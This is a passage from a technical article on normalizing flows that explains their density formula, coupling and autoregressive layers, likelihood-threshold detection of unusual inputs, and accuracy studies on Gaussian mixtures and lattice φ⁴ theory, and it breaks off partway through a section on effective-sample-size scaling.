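# Normalizing flows in high dimensions and the detection of unusual inputs to AI systems

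## How a normalizing flow assigns a density and how a threshold on it flags an input

A normalizing flow is a neural network that gives an exact probability density for any input. It passes the input through a chain of invertible steps, and training adjusts those steps so that the data come out looking like draws from a simple distribution. This is usually a standard Gaussian, which has mean zero and variance one in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains that the name describes this process, in which data points flow through the steps and the steps normalize them. Researchers use flows to generate images, sample the shapes of molecules and predict what a robot's camera will show next. Flows could also help detect unusual inputs. A deployed AI system sometimes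 receives inputs unlike anything in its training data, and its behaviour on them is hard to predict. A flow fitted to the training data could flag these inputs, because it ought to give them a low density.

Whether that alarm works depends on whether a flow's densities stay accurate as the number of dimensions grows, from a handful of measurements to the thousands of values in a small photograph, and whether those densities separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones. A flow can do well on the usual tests of accuracy and still fail as an alarm, partly because of how it computes a density.

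### The change-of-variables formula

Write x for the input, D for its number of coordinates and f for the whole chain of steps. The output f(x), the latent vector, also has D coordinates, since an invertible smooth map cannot change the dimension. The log-density of the input, or log-likelihood, is

log p(x) = log g(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The function g is the standard Gaussian density. Its logarithm at a latent vector z is −½‖z‖² − (D/2) log 2π, which falls with the squared distance from the origin. J(x) is the Jacobian, the D × D matrix of partial derivatives showing how each latent coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f multiplies the volume of a tiny region around x, and the logarithm of that factor is the volume term.

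The formula holds because a tiny region around x contains the same probability before and after the map. If f stretches the region to twice its volume, the same probability is spread over twice the space, so the density at x is twice the density at f(x). An input can therefore have a high density because its latent vector lies near the origin or because the flow stretches space strongly around it. When a flow consists of many steps, their volume terms add.

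### Layers that keep the determinant cheap

Computing the determinant of an arbitrary D × D matrix takes on the order of D³ operations. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so each step would take on the order of 1.9 trillion operations per image. Flow designers avoid this by choosing steps whose Jacobian is triangular, meaning that all entries on one side of the diagonal are zero. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the number of operations grows only in proportion to D.

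An affine coupling layer does this by splitting the input into two parts and leaving one unchanged. A neural network reads the unchanged part and outputs a shift t and a log-scale s for each coordinate of the other part. In the convention of *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020), each of those coordinates becomes (x + t) × exp(s), and the volume term is the sum of the log-scales. To invert the layer, the same network recomputes t and s from the unchanged part, and simple arithmetic recovers the other part. The network itself never has to be inverted, so it can be as complicated as the designer likes. The next layer changes the coordinates that this one left unchanged. RealNVP and Glow, two image flows from the 2010s, work this way.

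One layer can be computed by hand. Suppose the input is (1, 2), the layer leaves the 1 unchanged, and the network, given that 1, outputs a shift of −1.5 and a log-scale of 0.7.

- The second coordinate becomes (2 − 1.5) × exp(0.7) = 0.5 × 2.014 = 1.007, so the latent vector is (1, 1.007).
- The Gaussian log-density there is −½(1² + 1.007²) − log 2π = −1.007 − 1.838 = −2.845.
- The volume term is 0.7, which brings the log-likelihood to −2.845 + 0.7 = −2.145 nats, or a density of about 0.117.

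If the second coordinate were 4 instead of 2, the network's input would still be only the 1, so the shift, log-scale and volume term would not change. But the latent coordinate would be 2.5 × 2.014 = 5.034, and the log-likelihood would drop to −14.31. The shift acts as a prediction of 1.5 for the second coordinate when the first is 1, and the log-scale sets how heavily an error is penalized. For an error of 0.5, the best log-scale is log 2, about 0.69; a larger one lowers the Gaussian term by more than it raises the volume term. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude more generally that likelihood is high wherever the layers accurately predict the values they change, whatever the input depicts.

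An autoregressive layer applies the same idea to every coordinate in order, transforming each one using only those before it. *NF-VLA* (2026), a flow for controlling robots, uses the form zᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)/sᵢ, where a network computes the shift bᵢ and the scale sᵢ from the coordinates before xᵢ. The Jacobian is again triangular, and the volume term is minus the sum of the log sᵢ. A detector only needs to run the layer forwards, which takes one parallel pass to compute all the shifts and scales for a given input. Generating data means running the layer backwards, which is slower because the coordinates must be computed one at a time.

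In principle, a flow of this form can represent any well-behaved density. Papamakarios and colleagues show this by replacing each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier ones, which turns the density into a uniform one. A similar step then turns the uniform density into a Gaussian. A single affine layer is far more limited, but Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *STARFlow* that three or more, with the order of the coordinates alternating, can approximate any continuous density. These results concern what a flow can represent and do not guarantee that training will find that representation.

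Two other designs appear often in the literature. A continuous flow replaces the stack of layers with a differential equation that gradually moves the input toward the Gaussian. Its volume term is an integral along the path, and programs often estimate this integral with random probes. A transformer flow is an autoregressive flow in which a Transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, computes the shifts and scales, typically for one image patch at a time.

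### Training, bits per dimension and noise on pixels

Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training examples. With a Gaussian target, this means minimizing the average of ½‖f(x)‖² minus the volume term. The squared length pulls every latent vector toward the origin. The volume term keeps the flow from collapsing them all onto it, because this term approaches minus infinity as the map shrinks volumes toward zero. Maximizing likelihood also minimizes the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, an asymmetric measure of how much the two differ.

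Log-likelihoods scale with the number of coordinates, D, so papers on images usually report bits per dimension, where lower is better. *StAD* (2026), a method for fast likelihood estimates, gives the formula as −log p(x) / (D log 2) plus an offset. With no offset, the worked example comes to 2.145 / (2 × 0.693), or about 1.55 bits per dimension. For images, the offset accounts for pixel scale. If 256 brightness levels fill the range from −1 to 1, each level occupies 1/128 and the offset is 7 bits. A model that treats all 256 levels as equally likely then scores 8 bits per dimension.

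Bits per dimension can make large differences in density look small. For a 64×64 colour image, a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 85 nats, or a factor of e⁸⁵ in the density.

Pixel values raise a further problem because they are whole numbers. A flow can increase its likelihood without limit by putting ever narrower spikes of density on the 256 permitted values, while learning nothing useful about images. The standard remedy, dequantization, adds uniform noise as wide as one brightness level to every pixel. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, note that training on the noisy values maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a model of the original whole numbers. Because the noise is random, the same image gets a slightly different latent vector, and so a slightly different score, on every pass.

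### From a density to an alarm

Kirichenko and colleagues describe the basic detector, which needs no examples of anomalies:

1. Collect normal data, train the flow on one part and hold the rest back.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each held-back input.
3. Choose a false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that the alarm may wrongly flag, and set the threshold to match. With 1,000 held-back inputs and a rate of 5%, the threshold goes just above the 50th-lowest log-likelihood.
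4. In use, compute the log-likelihood of each new input and flag it if it falls below the threshold.

The threshold is set on held-back data because a flow may give its training examples higher likelihoods than new ones. A threshold based on the training examples would then be too high and flag too many normal inputs. A threshold set on held-back data gives roughly the chosen false positive rate as long as normal inputs keep coming from the same distribution. If the chosen rate is 5%, even a flow with meaningless densities would flag about 5% of normal inputs. The procedure does not control how many anomalies fall below the threshold.

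To measure that, researchers assemble a test set of known anomalies and usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly is scored as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose three normal inputs have log-likelihoods of −2, −3 and −5, and two anomalies have −4 and −9. The anomaly at −9 scores below all three normal inputs, and the one at −4 scores below two of them, so the detector orders five of the six possible pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, anomalies tend to receive higher likelihoods than normal inputs, so the detector tends to flag normal inputs instead of anomalies.

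AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds and does not depend on how rare anomalies are. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore raise so many false alarms that people ignore it. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies at a 5% false positive rate raises more than 55 false alarms for every anomaly it catches.

### What "accurate" can mean

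People who call a flow accurate may mean that its samples look right, that its density is correct where the data lie, or that its density is correct away from the data. A detector depends on the third property because most anomalies lie away from the data.

Good samples and good densities can come from different models, even within one paper. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary dequantization noise to train the version of their transformer flow, TarFlow, that achieved a record likelihood. When they tried to sample from a flow trained that way, they ran into constant numerical trouble and got no sensible images. To get good images, they trained separate models with Gaussian noise more than ten times as strong.

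Training optimizes the density where the data lie, and held-out log-likelihood tests it directly. A density must integrate to one, so a flow that raises it in one place has to lower it somewhere else, but the training objective doesn't determine where.

Kirichenko and colleagues prove a version of this. For any bounded density, any training set and any finite list of anomalous points, there is another density that matches the original at every training point, and so has the same training likelihood, but is arbitrarily high at the anomalies. To construct it, they keep the original density inside balls around the training points, small enough to hold at most half of the total probability, and move the rest into tiny balls around the anomalies.

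The example is artificial because the new density is zero almost everywhere else, so a few fresh normal inputs would expose it. They would not expose a density that keeps 99% of a good one and spreads the remaining 1% over some region of anomalies. The log-likelihood of any normal input would drop by at most about 0.01 nats, which for a 64×64 colour image is about a millionth of a bit per dimension, far too little to notice in a benchmark score. But if the region is small enough, the density inside it can exceed the density at every normal input. Good held-out likelihood therefore cannot rule out that a model assigns higher density to some anomalies than to any normal input.

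The training objective would barely penalize a flow for misplacing its probability, though this doesn't show that trained flows do so. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a flow's inductive biases, the tendencies that its architecture and training procedure build in, determine where it places its probability. On photographs, those biases can produce likelihood inversion, in which the flow assigns higher likelihoods to images from another dataset than to its training data.

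### Where flows stand in 2026

Flows trailed other image generators for years, until TarFlow appeared in December 2024. It reached 2.99 bits per dimension on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, a standard test set of varied photographs. This improved on Glow's 3.81 and on the 3.20 of the best earlier model of any type in Zhai and colleagues' comparison. The record has since passed to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Shen and colleagues reported 2.91 in October 2025.

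Work on TarFlow's successors has mostly aimed at better images. Image quality is usually measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images as a trained network represents them; lower is better. STARFlow (June 2025) runs a transformer flow on the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network that shrinks an image and then rebuilds it. It scored 2.40 on 256-pixel ImageNet, against 5.56 for a TarFlow of similar size, and its text-to-image version has 3.8 billion parameters. *STARFlow-V* (2025) extended the approach to video. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced iTARFlow, which trains across a range of noise levels and cleans up its samples in several passes. Its FID on 64-pixel ImageNet was 1.68, down from TarFlow's 2.66 and close to the 1.55 of a strong diffusion model, though some samples still come out blurred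 or with the background collapsed to black. An outside group, Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues, reported in *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) that they could not reproduce one of TarFlow's published FID scores at this resolution. That result concerns sample quality, not TarFlow's likelihood score of 2.99 bits per dimension.

These gains came partly from changing what the density describes. STARFlow's flow gives a density for the compressed code, not for the image. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026), which models molecules, leaves out the autoencoder for this reason, because it needs exact densities to reweight its samples. A flow trained with Gaussian noise gives exact densities for noisy images, but the change-of-variables formula does not cover the later step of removing the noise. Training without noise makes the samples much worse. When Ruscio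 and colleagues trained iTARFlow on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its FID rose from 6.55 to 40.83. Their own method trains a flow along the whole path from noise to data. It recovers exact densities for clean images and produces much better samples than the flow trained on clean images.

The same condition applies to flows inside systems that act. Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, trained a flow to predict the next frame of the game Flappy Bird from past frames and actions. A planner using its predictions cleared 100 pipes in all ten test games. The researchers, too, state that their exact likelihoods refer to noise-smoothed observations. An engineer using such a flow to flag unusual inputs would have to add the same noise to every input before scoring it, and anomalies in detail finer than the noise would be hard to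 detect from the score.

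## Synthetic mixtures from 4 to 400 dimensions

When data come from a known formula, researchers can draw as many fresh samples as they like and compare them with a flow's own, which gives a clean check of how the flow's accuracy changes with dimension. Coccaro, Letizia and colleagues (2023) tested four flows this way in *Comparative Study of Coupling and Autoregressive Flows through Robust Statistical Tests*, at eight settings from 4 to 400 dimensions. By their main test, the best flow was about as accurate in 200 dimensions as in 4. However, that result concerns samples more than log-densities, and the data were simpler than the number of dimensions suggests.

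### The data and the four flows

Each dataset came from a mixture of three Gaussian clusters with random weights. For every cluster and coordinate, the researchers picked a random mean between 0 and 10 and a random standard deviation between 0 and 1. The coordinates are independent within a cluster but correlated across the whole dataset, because a point's cluster affects all its coordinates. A histogram of a single coordinate often has several peaks. The training set had 100,000 points regardless of dimension, which Coccaro and colleagues call large for 4 dimensions and undersized for 100 or more.

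Two of the flows use the affine layers described earlier, which only shift and scale each coordinate. RealNVP is the coupling version, and MAF (masked autoregressive flow) is the autoregressive version. The other two, C-RQS (coupling) and A-RQS (autoregressive), replace the shift and scale with a rational-quadratic spline, a smooth rising curve made of several pieces, each a ratio of two quadratic polynomials. A neural network sets where the pieces join and the curve's slope at each join. The spline can stretch one part of an axis and squeeze another, so unlike a shift and scale, it can turn a histogram with three peaks into a single bell.

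RealNVP, MAF and C-RQS had 5 or 10 layers, and A-RQS had 2. The researchers tried different combinations of layer count, network width and number of spline pieces. They trained ten copies of each combination on different training samples, then chose the combination with the best average result. The study took about 1,360 training runs and several months of GPU time.

### Three tests with calibrated thresholds

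Each test compares 100,000 points generated by the flow with 100,000 fresh points from the mixture.

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one coordinate at a time and finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. The researchers averaged this gap over all coordinates and multiplied it by √(N/2), which is about 224 for N = 100,000 points.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both samples onto random directions, twice as many as there are dimensions, and averages the area between the two cumulative curves.
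- The third test computes the correlation matrix of each sample and measures the overall size of the difference between them (the Frobenius norm), with a correction for dimension.

Two samples from the same mixture differ slightly. To measure how much, Coccaro and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated comparisons in which both samples came from the true mixture, and used the results to set rejection thresholds at one, two and three sigma. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the most sensitive, so they ranked the flows by it. They made the test sample as large as the training sample because a flow cannot be expected to reproduce the distribution more precisely than its training data allow. With smaller test samples, they report, the flows' output was effectively indistinguishable from samples from the true mixture.

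### Results by architecture

The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over ten trainings, of the scaled Kolmogorov–Smirnov value for the best version of each flow. Two large samples from the same distribution have an average value of about 0.87.

| Dimensions | RealNVP | MAF | C-RQS | A-RQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.5 ± 0.4 | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| 8 | 2.2 ± 0.5 | 1.3 ± 0.2 | 2.4 ± 0.6 | 1.6 ± 0.5 |
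| 16 | 2.6 ± 0.3 | 1.6 ± 0.2 | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 0.3 |
| 32 | 2.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 1.9 ± 0.3 |
| 64 | 2.3 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 2.4 ± 0.9 | 1.5 ± 0.2 |
| 100 | 3.2 ± 1.3 | 2.2 ± 0.8 | unstable | 1.4 ± 0.2 |
| 200 | 6.3 ± 2.3 | 3.7 ± 1.4 | unstable | 1.3 ± 0.2 |
| 400 | 8.4 ± 2.4 | 4.3 ± 1.8 | unstable | 2.2 ± 0.9 |

Coccaro and colleagues conclude that A-RQS performs almost independently of dimension. The tests generally did not reject its average version at three sigma, or its best single training at two. But its results in 400 dimensions are weaker than that conclusion implies. Its average Kolmogorov–Smirnov value there was 2.2, which probably counts as a rejection, because chance alone produces a value above 1.8 in only about 0.3% of tests on a single coordinate, and averaging over coordinates normally narrows the spread. The error in the correlations also jumped, from 1.0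 in 200 dimensions to 11 in 400, where MAF scored 8. The best of the ten A-RQS trainings did much better, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov value of 1.2 and a correlation error of 2.7.

RealNVP's value grew fivefold between 4 and 400 dimensions, and MAF's almost threefold. The sliced Wasserstein distances in 400 dimensions follow the same order, at 21 for RealNVP, 14 for MAF and 6.9 for A-RQS. Some of MAF's decline is due to luck in training, since its best copy scored 1.7 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in 400 dimensions, while RealNVP's best copy still scored 5.3. C-RQS was already failing at 64 dimensions, where only a small fraction of its training runs converged. The researchers think more regularization and tuning would probably help, but they applied the same small amount to all four flows.

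The structure of the mixture suggests why two spline layers beat ten affine ones. Suppose the first layer works through the coordinates in order. Where an early coordinate has several peaks, the spline merges them into one. A few coordinates are enough to identify a point's cluster, and given the cluster, every later coordinate is a Gaussian that needs only a shift and a scale. The first layer leaves the first coordinate unchanged, but a second layer, with the coordinates in a new order, can transform it. Going from 100 dimensions to 400 therefore adds 300 coordinates that each need only a shift and a scale. An affine layer cannot merge peaks, so MAF and RealNVP have to do it indirectly, over many layers.

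### What the tests leave out

None of the three tests evaluates the flow's log-density at a point, and their values do not determine how wrong it is. RealNVP's score of 8.4 means that its cumulative curves were off by about 0.038 on average. In 400 dimensions, two different errors could produce that gap. If the flow gave one cluster 3.8 percentage points too much weight at another's expense, the gap would appear in every coordinate that separates the two clusters, but the average log-density would be off by only about 0.004 nats. If the flow shifted each of 400 independent Gaussian coordinates by a tenth of a standard deviation, the gap would be about the same, but the average log-density would be off by nearly 2 nats.

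The tests barely detect some errors. For example, three coordinates might each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, with the third always the product of the first two. No two are correlated, yet half of the eight combinations never occur. A flow that treated the three as independent would pass the first and third tests. Random projections could reveal the error in three dimensions, but in 400 each projection adds up hundreds of coordinates, which tends to hide such patterns by bringing the distribution close to a bell curve.

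The tests also cover only regions where samples fall. Halfway between two cluster centres in 400 dimensions, the true log-density is typically more than 2,000 nats below either peak. A flow could be wrong there by 1,000 nats, and 100,000 samples from the mixture would not reveal the error because none would fall there. A detector of unusual inputs depends on the densities in such regions.

### How many layers high dimensions require

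RealNVP's decline raises the question of whether ten layers were too few. Theory gives a partial answer, starting with the simplest part of a flow's job, which is whitening: bringing the mean to zero and the covariance matrix to the identity. Draxler, Schnörr and Köthe (2022), in *Whitening Convergence Rate of Coupling-based Normalizing Flows*, split the training loss into two KL divergences. One runs from the data to the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and they call it non-Gaussianity. The other runs from that Gaussian to the standard one. With mean m and covariance Σ, this second part is

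S = ½(‖m‖² + tr Σ − D − log det Σ)

and whitening means reducing it to zero. A coupling layer can remove all linear correlation between the half of the coordinates it changes and the half it leaves alone, and the next step, which rescales and shifts each coordinate by fixed learned amounts, can give every coordinate a variance of one. Correlations inside each half remain, so the next block first rotates the data at random to mix the halves. The researchers prove that S shrinks at least exponentially with the number of blocks. Once S is small, each block multiplies it by a factor that their bound puts between 1/2 and 5/9 in any dimension. At that rate, ten blocks reduce S to somewhere between a thousandth and three thousandths of its starting value, in 400 dimensions as in 4.

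Conditioning one half on the other makes this possible. Gaussianization, an older kind of flow, rotates the data and then reshapes each coordinate separately. *On the Convergence Rate of Gaussianization with Random Rotations* (Draxler, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) compares it with coupling flows by counting parameters. A covariance matrix contains D(D+1)/2 free numbers. A Gaussianization layer with a random rotation can adjust D of them, so fitting a Gaussian exactly takes at least (D+1)/2 layers, or 201 for D = 400. A coupling block can adjust D²/4 + D, so the minimum is 2 blocks in any dimension, and Koehler and colleagues had already proved that 48 are always enough. Near convergence in 400 dimensions, a Gaussianization layer removes about 0.5% of the remaining loss, while a coupling block halves it, so matching one block takes about 139 layers.

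For non-Gaussian data, how the number of layers needed grows with dimension depends on how the coordinates relate to each other. Draxler and colleagues tested this with Gaussianization on toy datasets. The number of layers grew in proportion to the dimension when each new coordinate depended on all the earlier ones, or was independent noise added to a small core. It stayed roughly constant when each new coordinate depended on the same small core, because the extra coordinates repeated information about the core and made it easier to find. The mixtures of Coccaro and colleagues resemble this second case, where the cluster corresponds to the core.

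A coupling flow also has to connect every coordinate with every other. Gao, Isaacson and Krause (2020) show in *i-flow* that when the number of dimensions D is greater than five, 2⌈log₂ D⌉ layers are enough to capture all correlations. They number the coordinates from 0 to D − 1 in binary. The first pair of layers splits the coordinates by their last digit, and each layer transforms one half based on the other. The next pair splits them by the second-to-last digit, and so on. Any two coordinates have numbers that differ in at least one digit, so at least one split separates them. Numbering 400 coordinates takes nine binary digits, which gives 18 layers.

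RealNVP had at most 10 layers in the mixture study, and those layers alternated between the same two halves, so having too few layers may explain part of its decline. It cannot be the whole explanation, because MAF conditions each coordinate on all those before it and still got worse, while A-RQS did well with two layers. The figure of 18 also assumes infinitely wide networks, so it does not establish how large a real network must be or how many examples it needs.

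### Which densities each kind of flow can represent

Whitening gives data zero mean and identity covariance but doesn't change its underlying shape, so a mixture of three clusters remains a mixture of three clusters. It was hard to settle whether stacked affine coupling layers can remove this non-Gaussianity. Earlier proofs relied on layers that become numerically unstable as the error shrinks, and they established only weak forms of convergence, which guarantee good samples but not good densities. Draxler and colleagues point out that a model can come arbitrarily close to the data in Wasserstein distance while its KL divergence is infinite. The same limitation applies to the sliced Wasserstein test above.

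Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, give a proof that uses only well-behaved layers. They add affine coupling blocks one at a time and train each to lower the loss as far as it can. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the improvements must shrink toward zero. They then prove that another block can always lower the loss unless the latent vectors follow an exact standard Gaussian. The proof covers continuous densities that are positive everywhere and have finite mean and variance, which includes the mixtures. It does not bound the number of blocks, and they only conjecture that the KL divergence also goes to zero.

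Unlike RealNVP, its predecessor NICE keeps the volume term constant. Draxler and colleagues prove that a flow with a constant volume term has exactly as many peaks as its latent distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian, the density at an input depends only on how far its latent vector lies from the origin, and the flow has one peak. NICE therefore couldn't represent three separate clusters with any number of layers, although a latent distribution with several peaks would remove this limit.

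### How much structure the mixtures supply

These results describe what flows can represent given enough layers and unlimited data. With limited data, density estimation faces the curse of dimensionality, which means that without assumptions about the density, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (Papamakarios, 2019) illustrates this with points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. One way to estimate the density at a location is to count the points within a distance of 0.01. In eight dimensions, it would take more than a thousand trillion points to expect one that close. Histograms have the same problem, since ten bins per axis make 10⁴⁰⁰ bins in 400 dimensions.

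Every practical method therefore assumes some structure. Papamakarios lists smoothness, symmetries, weak dependence between measurements, and a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that the data vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. The mixtures fill all their dimensions, but they have plenty of structure of another kind. Three means and three standard deviations per coordinate, plus two free weights, describe a mixture completely. For D = 400, these 6D + 2 parameters come to 2,402, while the training set contains 40 million numbers, so anyone who knew the formula could fit it accurately. Adding dimensions also makes the clusters easier to tell apart, because the typical distance between two centres grows from about 8 in 4 dimensions to about 82 in 400, while the spread of each cluster along the line between them stays below 1.

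A single Gaussian with arbitrary correlations has only one peak, but describing it in 400 dimensions takes 80,600 numbers. *Testing the boundaries* (Reyes-González and Torre, 2022), an early study by two members of the same group, tested flows on both single Gaussians and mixtures in up to 100 dimensions. On mixtures of Gaussians, A-RQS was close to perfect in every dimension tested, while the two affine flows did well up to 16 dimensions and then declined steadily. On single Gaussians with random correlations, RealNVP's accuracy dropped noticeably above 8 dimensions and MAF's began to fall above 16, even with 300,000 training points. The researchers left A-RQS out of this second comparison because its training was unstable on such simple data, although it handles mixtures well even in 200 dimensions. How well a flow performs in high dimensions depends on whether its layers suit the dependence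 in the data, so good results on clusters can't be assumed to hold for photographs.

### Comparisons with known log-densities

Two studies from 2026 examine log-densities directly. *MATCH* (2026) proposes an anomaly detector based on a continuous flow and includes a test on "two moons", a standard pattern of two interlocking crescents, in increasing numbers of dimensions. The continuous flow scored between 1.3 and 2.0 bits per dimension throughout. RealNVP's score was negative in every case above two dimensions, which *MATCH* treats as a breakdown. However, a correct model can also have a negative score, because a density confined to a small volume can be far greater than one. Only a comparison with the true log-density would show which model was wrong, and by how much.

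El Baz, Giannessi and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Flow-Based Surrogates for High-Dimensional Likelihoods in Experimental Neutrino Physics*. They trained a flow to reproduce a 110-parameter likelihood function from a neutrino experiment, which they could compute at any point up to a constant factor. They then drew 500,000 samples from the flow and compared the two densities at each one. The effective sample size, the fraction of samples that remain useful after reweighting to the true distribution, was 98%, compared with about 5% for a Gaussian approximation. A value of 98% implies that the ratio of true to modelled density varied by about 14% from sample to sample, or roughly 0.14 nats. For the Gaussian, the ratios spanned more than ten orders of magnitude.

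This is strong evidence that a flow's log-densities can be accurate point by point in more than 100 dimensions. The conditions were favourable, though. Only 10 of the 110 parameters affect the predictions non-linearly, so El Baz and colleagues used autoregressive splines for those 10 and affine coupling layers, which need less compute, for the rest. They started the flow from the Gaussian approximation, and training required about as many evaluations of the true likelihood as their reference simulation of 4.2 million steps. But someone building an alarm has only examples of normal inputs, without the true density. The comparison also used points that the flow itself generated, so it measures accuracy where the flow places its probability, not in the remote regions where anomalies would lie.

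## Lattice physics: errors that grow with system size, and the effect of the training direction

Lattice field theory is a stricter test of a flow's log-densities, because researchers can compute the true density of any sample up to one constant factor. Physicists who study fields, quantities with a value at every point in space and time, often replace space and time with a grid of sites, the lattice, and store one or more numbers at each site. A full set of these numbers is a configuration, φ, with probability density

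p(φ) = exp(−S(φ)) / Z

The action S has an explicit formula, but computing the constant Z, which makes the total probability one, would require integrating over every possible configuration. Researchers can measure how a flow's error varies from sample to sample without knowing Z, because Z shifts every log-density by the same amount. They can also sample the true distribution without the flow, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which alters a configuration in many random steps. These samples let them check the flow at points it did not generate. The 98% effective sample size that El Baz and colleagues reported was instead calculated from the flow's own samples.

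Much of this work uses φ⁴ theory, which has one real number per site, so the number of dimensions D equals the number of sites. In two dimensions, its action is

S(φ) = Σₓ [−2κ φₓ (φ_right + φ_up) + (1 − 2λ) φₓ² + λ φₓ⁴]

where φ_right and φ_up are the values at two neighbours of site x. The term with κ makes a configuration more probable when neighbours have the same sign. At small κ, the average of φ over the lattice stays near zero. Above a critical κ, about 0.27 when λ = 0.022, the distribution splits into two peaks, one with mostly positive values and one with mostly negative values. Near the critical κ, distant sites vary together and Markov chains slow down, because each configuration closely resembles the last. A flow generates every sample independently, and reweighting then corrects for its errors.

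### How small errors add up

The weight of a sample is w = p/q, where q is the flow's density. The unknown Z multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the effective sample size (ESS) of N samples:

ESS = (Σw)² / (N Σw²)

The ESS is 1 when all the weights are equal and approaches its minimum, 1/N, when one weight is much larger than all the others combined.

Suppose each of the D sites adds an independent error of variance v to the log-density. The log-weight then has variance Dv and, as a sum of many independent terms, roughly a Gaussian distribution with some mean m. For such a distribution, the average of w is exp(m + Dv/2) and the average of w² is exp(2m + 2Dv). Dividing the square of the first by the second gives

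ESS ≈ exp(−Dv)

If v = 0.01, a typical error of 0.1 nats per site, the ESS is 0.37 in 100 dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32×32 colour image, the ESS is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the typical error in the total log-density is only √30.72, or about 5.5 nats.

The ESS falls so fast because reweighting exponentiates the errors. A detector compares log-densities directly, so the same errors harm it much less. Under an exact standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the log-densities of ordinary samples have a standard deviation of √(D/2), about 39 nats. An independent error of 5.5 nats would raise that to 39.6. The spread and the error both grow with the square root of D, so their ratio is the same in any dimension. A flow that is useless for reweighting can therefore still rank ordinary inputs almost correctly. The error is also far smaller than the likelihood gaps between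 some image datasets, which can exceed 2,000 nats. It would lower the average held-out log-likelihood by only Dv/2, or 15 nats, which is 0.007 bits per dimension.

Physicists often use the flow's samples as proposals that a Markov chain accepts or rejects according to their weights, instead of reweighting them. Komijani and Marinkovic (2023), in *Generative models for scalar field theories*, show that if the log-weights are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the chain accepts a fraction erfc(σ/2) of proposals, where erfc is the complementary error function. With v = 0.01, the chain accepts 48% of proposals in 100 dimensions and about 0.009% in 3,072. The acceptance rate falls roughly as exp(−Dv/4), much more slowly than the ESS, so the same flow can look far better if a paper reports its acceptance rate instead of its ESS.

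### Measured effective sample sizes

Qian (2026), in *A few-parameter flow for lattice φ⁴ theory fitted by linear least squares*, measured the decline for a small continuous flow. At each moment the flow moves a configuration by a weighted sum of 16 fixed functions, and Qian fitted its 240 coefficients to about 1,000 configurations from a Markov chain. The table gives the results at the critical κ. The last column shows what the ESS would have been if the error per site had stayed at its 8×8 level.

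| Lattice | Dimensions | Measured ESS | −log ESS per site | ESS at the 8×8 error level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 64 | 0.90 | 0.0017 | 0.90 |
| 16×16 | 256 | 0.39 | 0.0037 | 0.66 |
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 0.013 | 0.0042 | 0.19 |

Under the simple formula, −log ESS per site equals v at every lattice size. At the critical point it more than doubles between the smallest and largest lattices, probably because correlations there extend across the whole lattice, so the flow must reproduce longer ones on a larger lattice. At κ of 0.26 and below, where correlations are short, it stays between 0.0005 and 0.0013 at every size, much closer to the formula.

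When Qian repeated the fits with 16,384 configurations instead of 1,024, the average ESS barely changed, going from 0.408 to 0.416 on the 16×16 lattice and from 0.0139 to 0.0135 on the 32×32 lattice. Estimation error would have shrunk with 16 times the data, so the limit must lie in what this flow can represent or in how the fit chooses its coefficients.

Other designs give a similar error per site. In *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows* (2026), five flows with different curves in their coupling layers reached an ESS between 32% and 40% on a 20×20 lattice, which corresponds to a v between 0.0023 and 0.0029. Affine layers had the lowest ESS, and splines reached 34%. The choice of curve mattered much less here than in the tests on Gaussian mixtures.

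A flow with fewer parameters can outperform a larger one. *Machine-learning approaches to accelerating lattice simulations* (Lawrence, 2025) reviews three flows for the same two-dimensional gauge theory, a type of theory that places matrices or phases on the links between sites. The flow with 8 parameters had an ESS below 1%, the one with 420 reached 70%, and the one with about a million reached 48%. The 420-parameter flow was based on an earlier theoretical construction by the physicist Martin Lüscher, and such knowledge of the target is rarely available for photographs or text.

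### Why no single scaling law covers all flows

The exponential formula holds exactly under narrow conditions. Abbott, Albergo and colleagues (2022), in *Aspects of scaling and scalability for flow-based sampling of lattice QCD*, derive it for a flow that transforms each site using only nearby sites, when researchers apply it to a larger lattice without retraining. If the lattice is much wider than the distance over which sites influence one another, it divides into nearly independent blocks, and the ESS is the product of the blocks' values:

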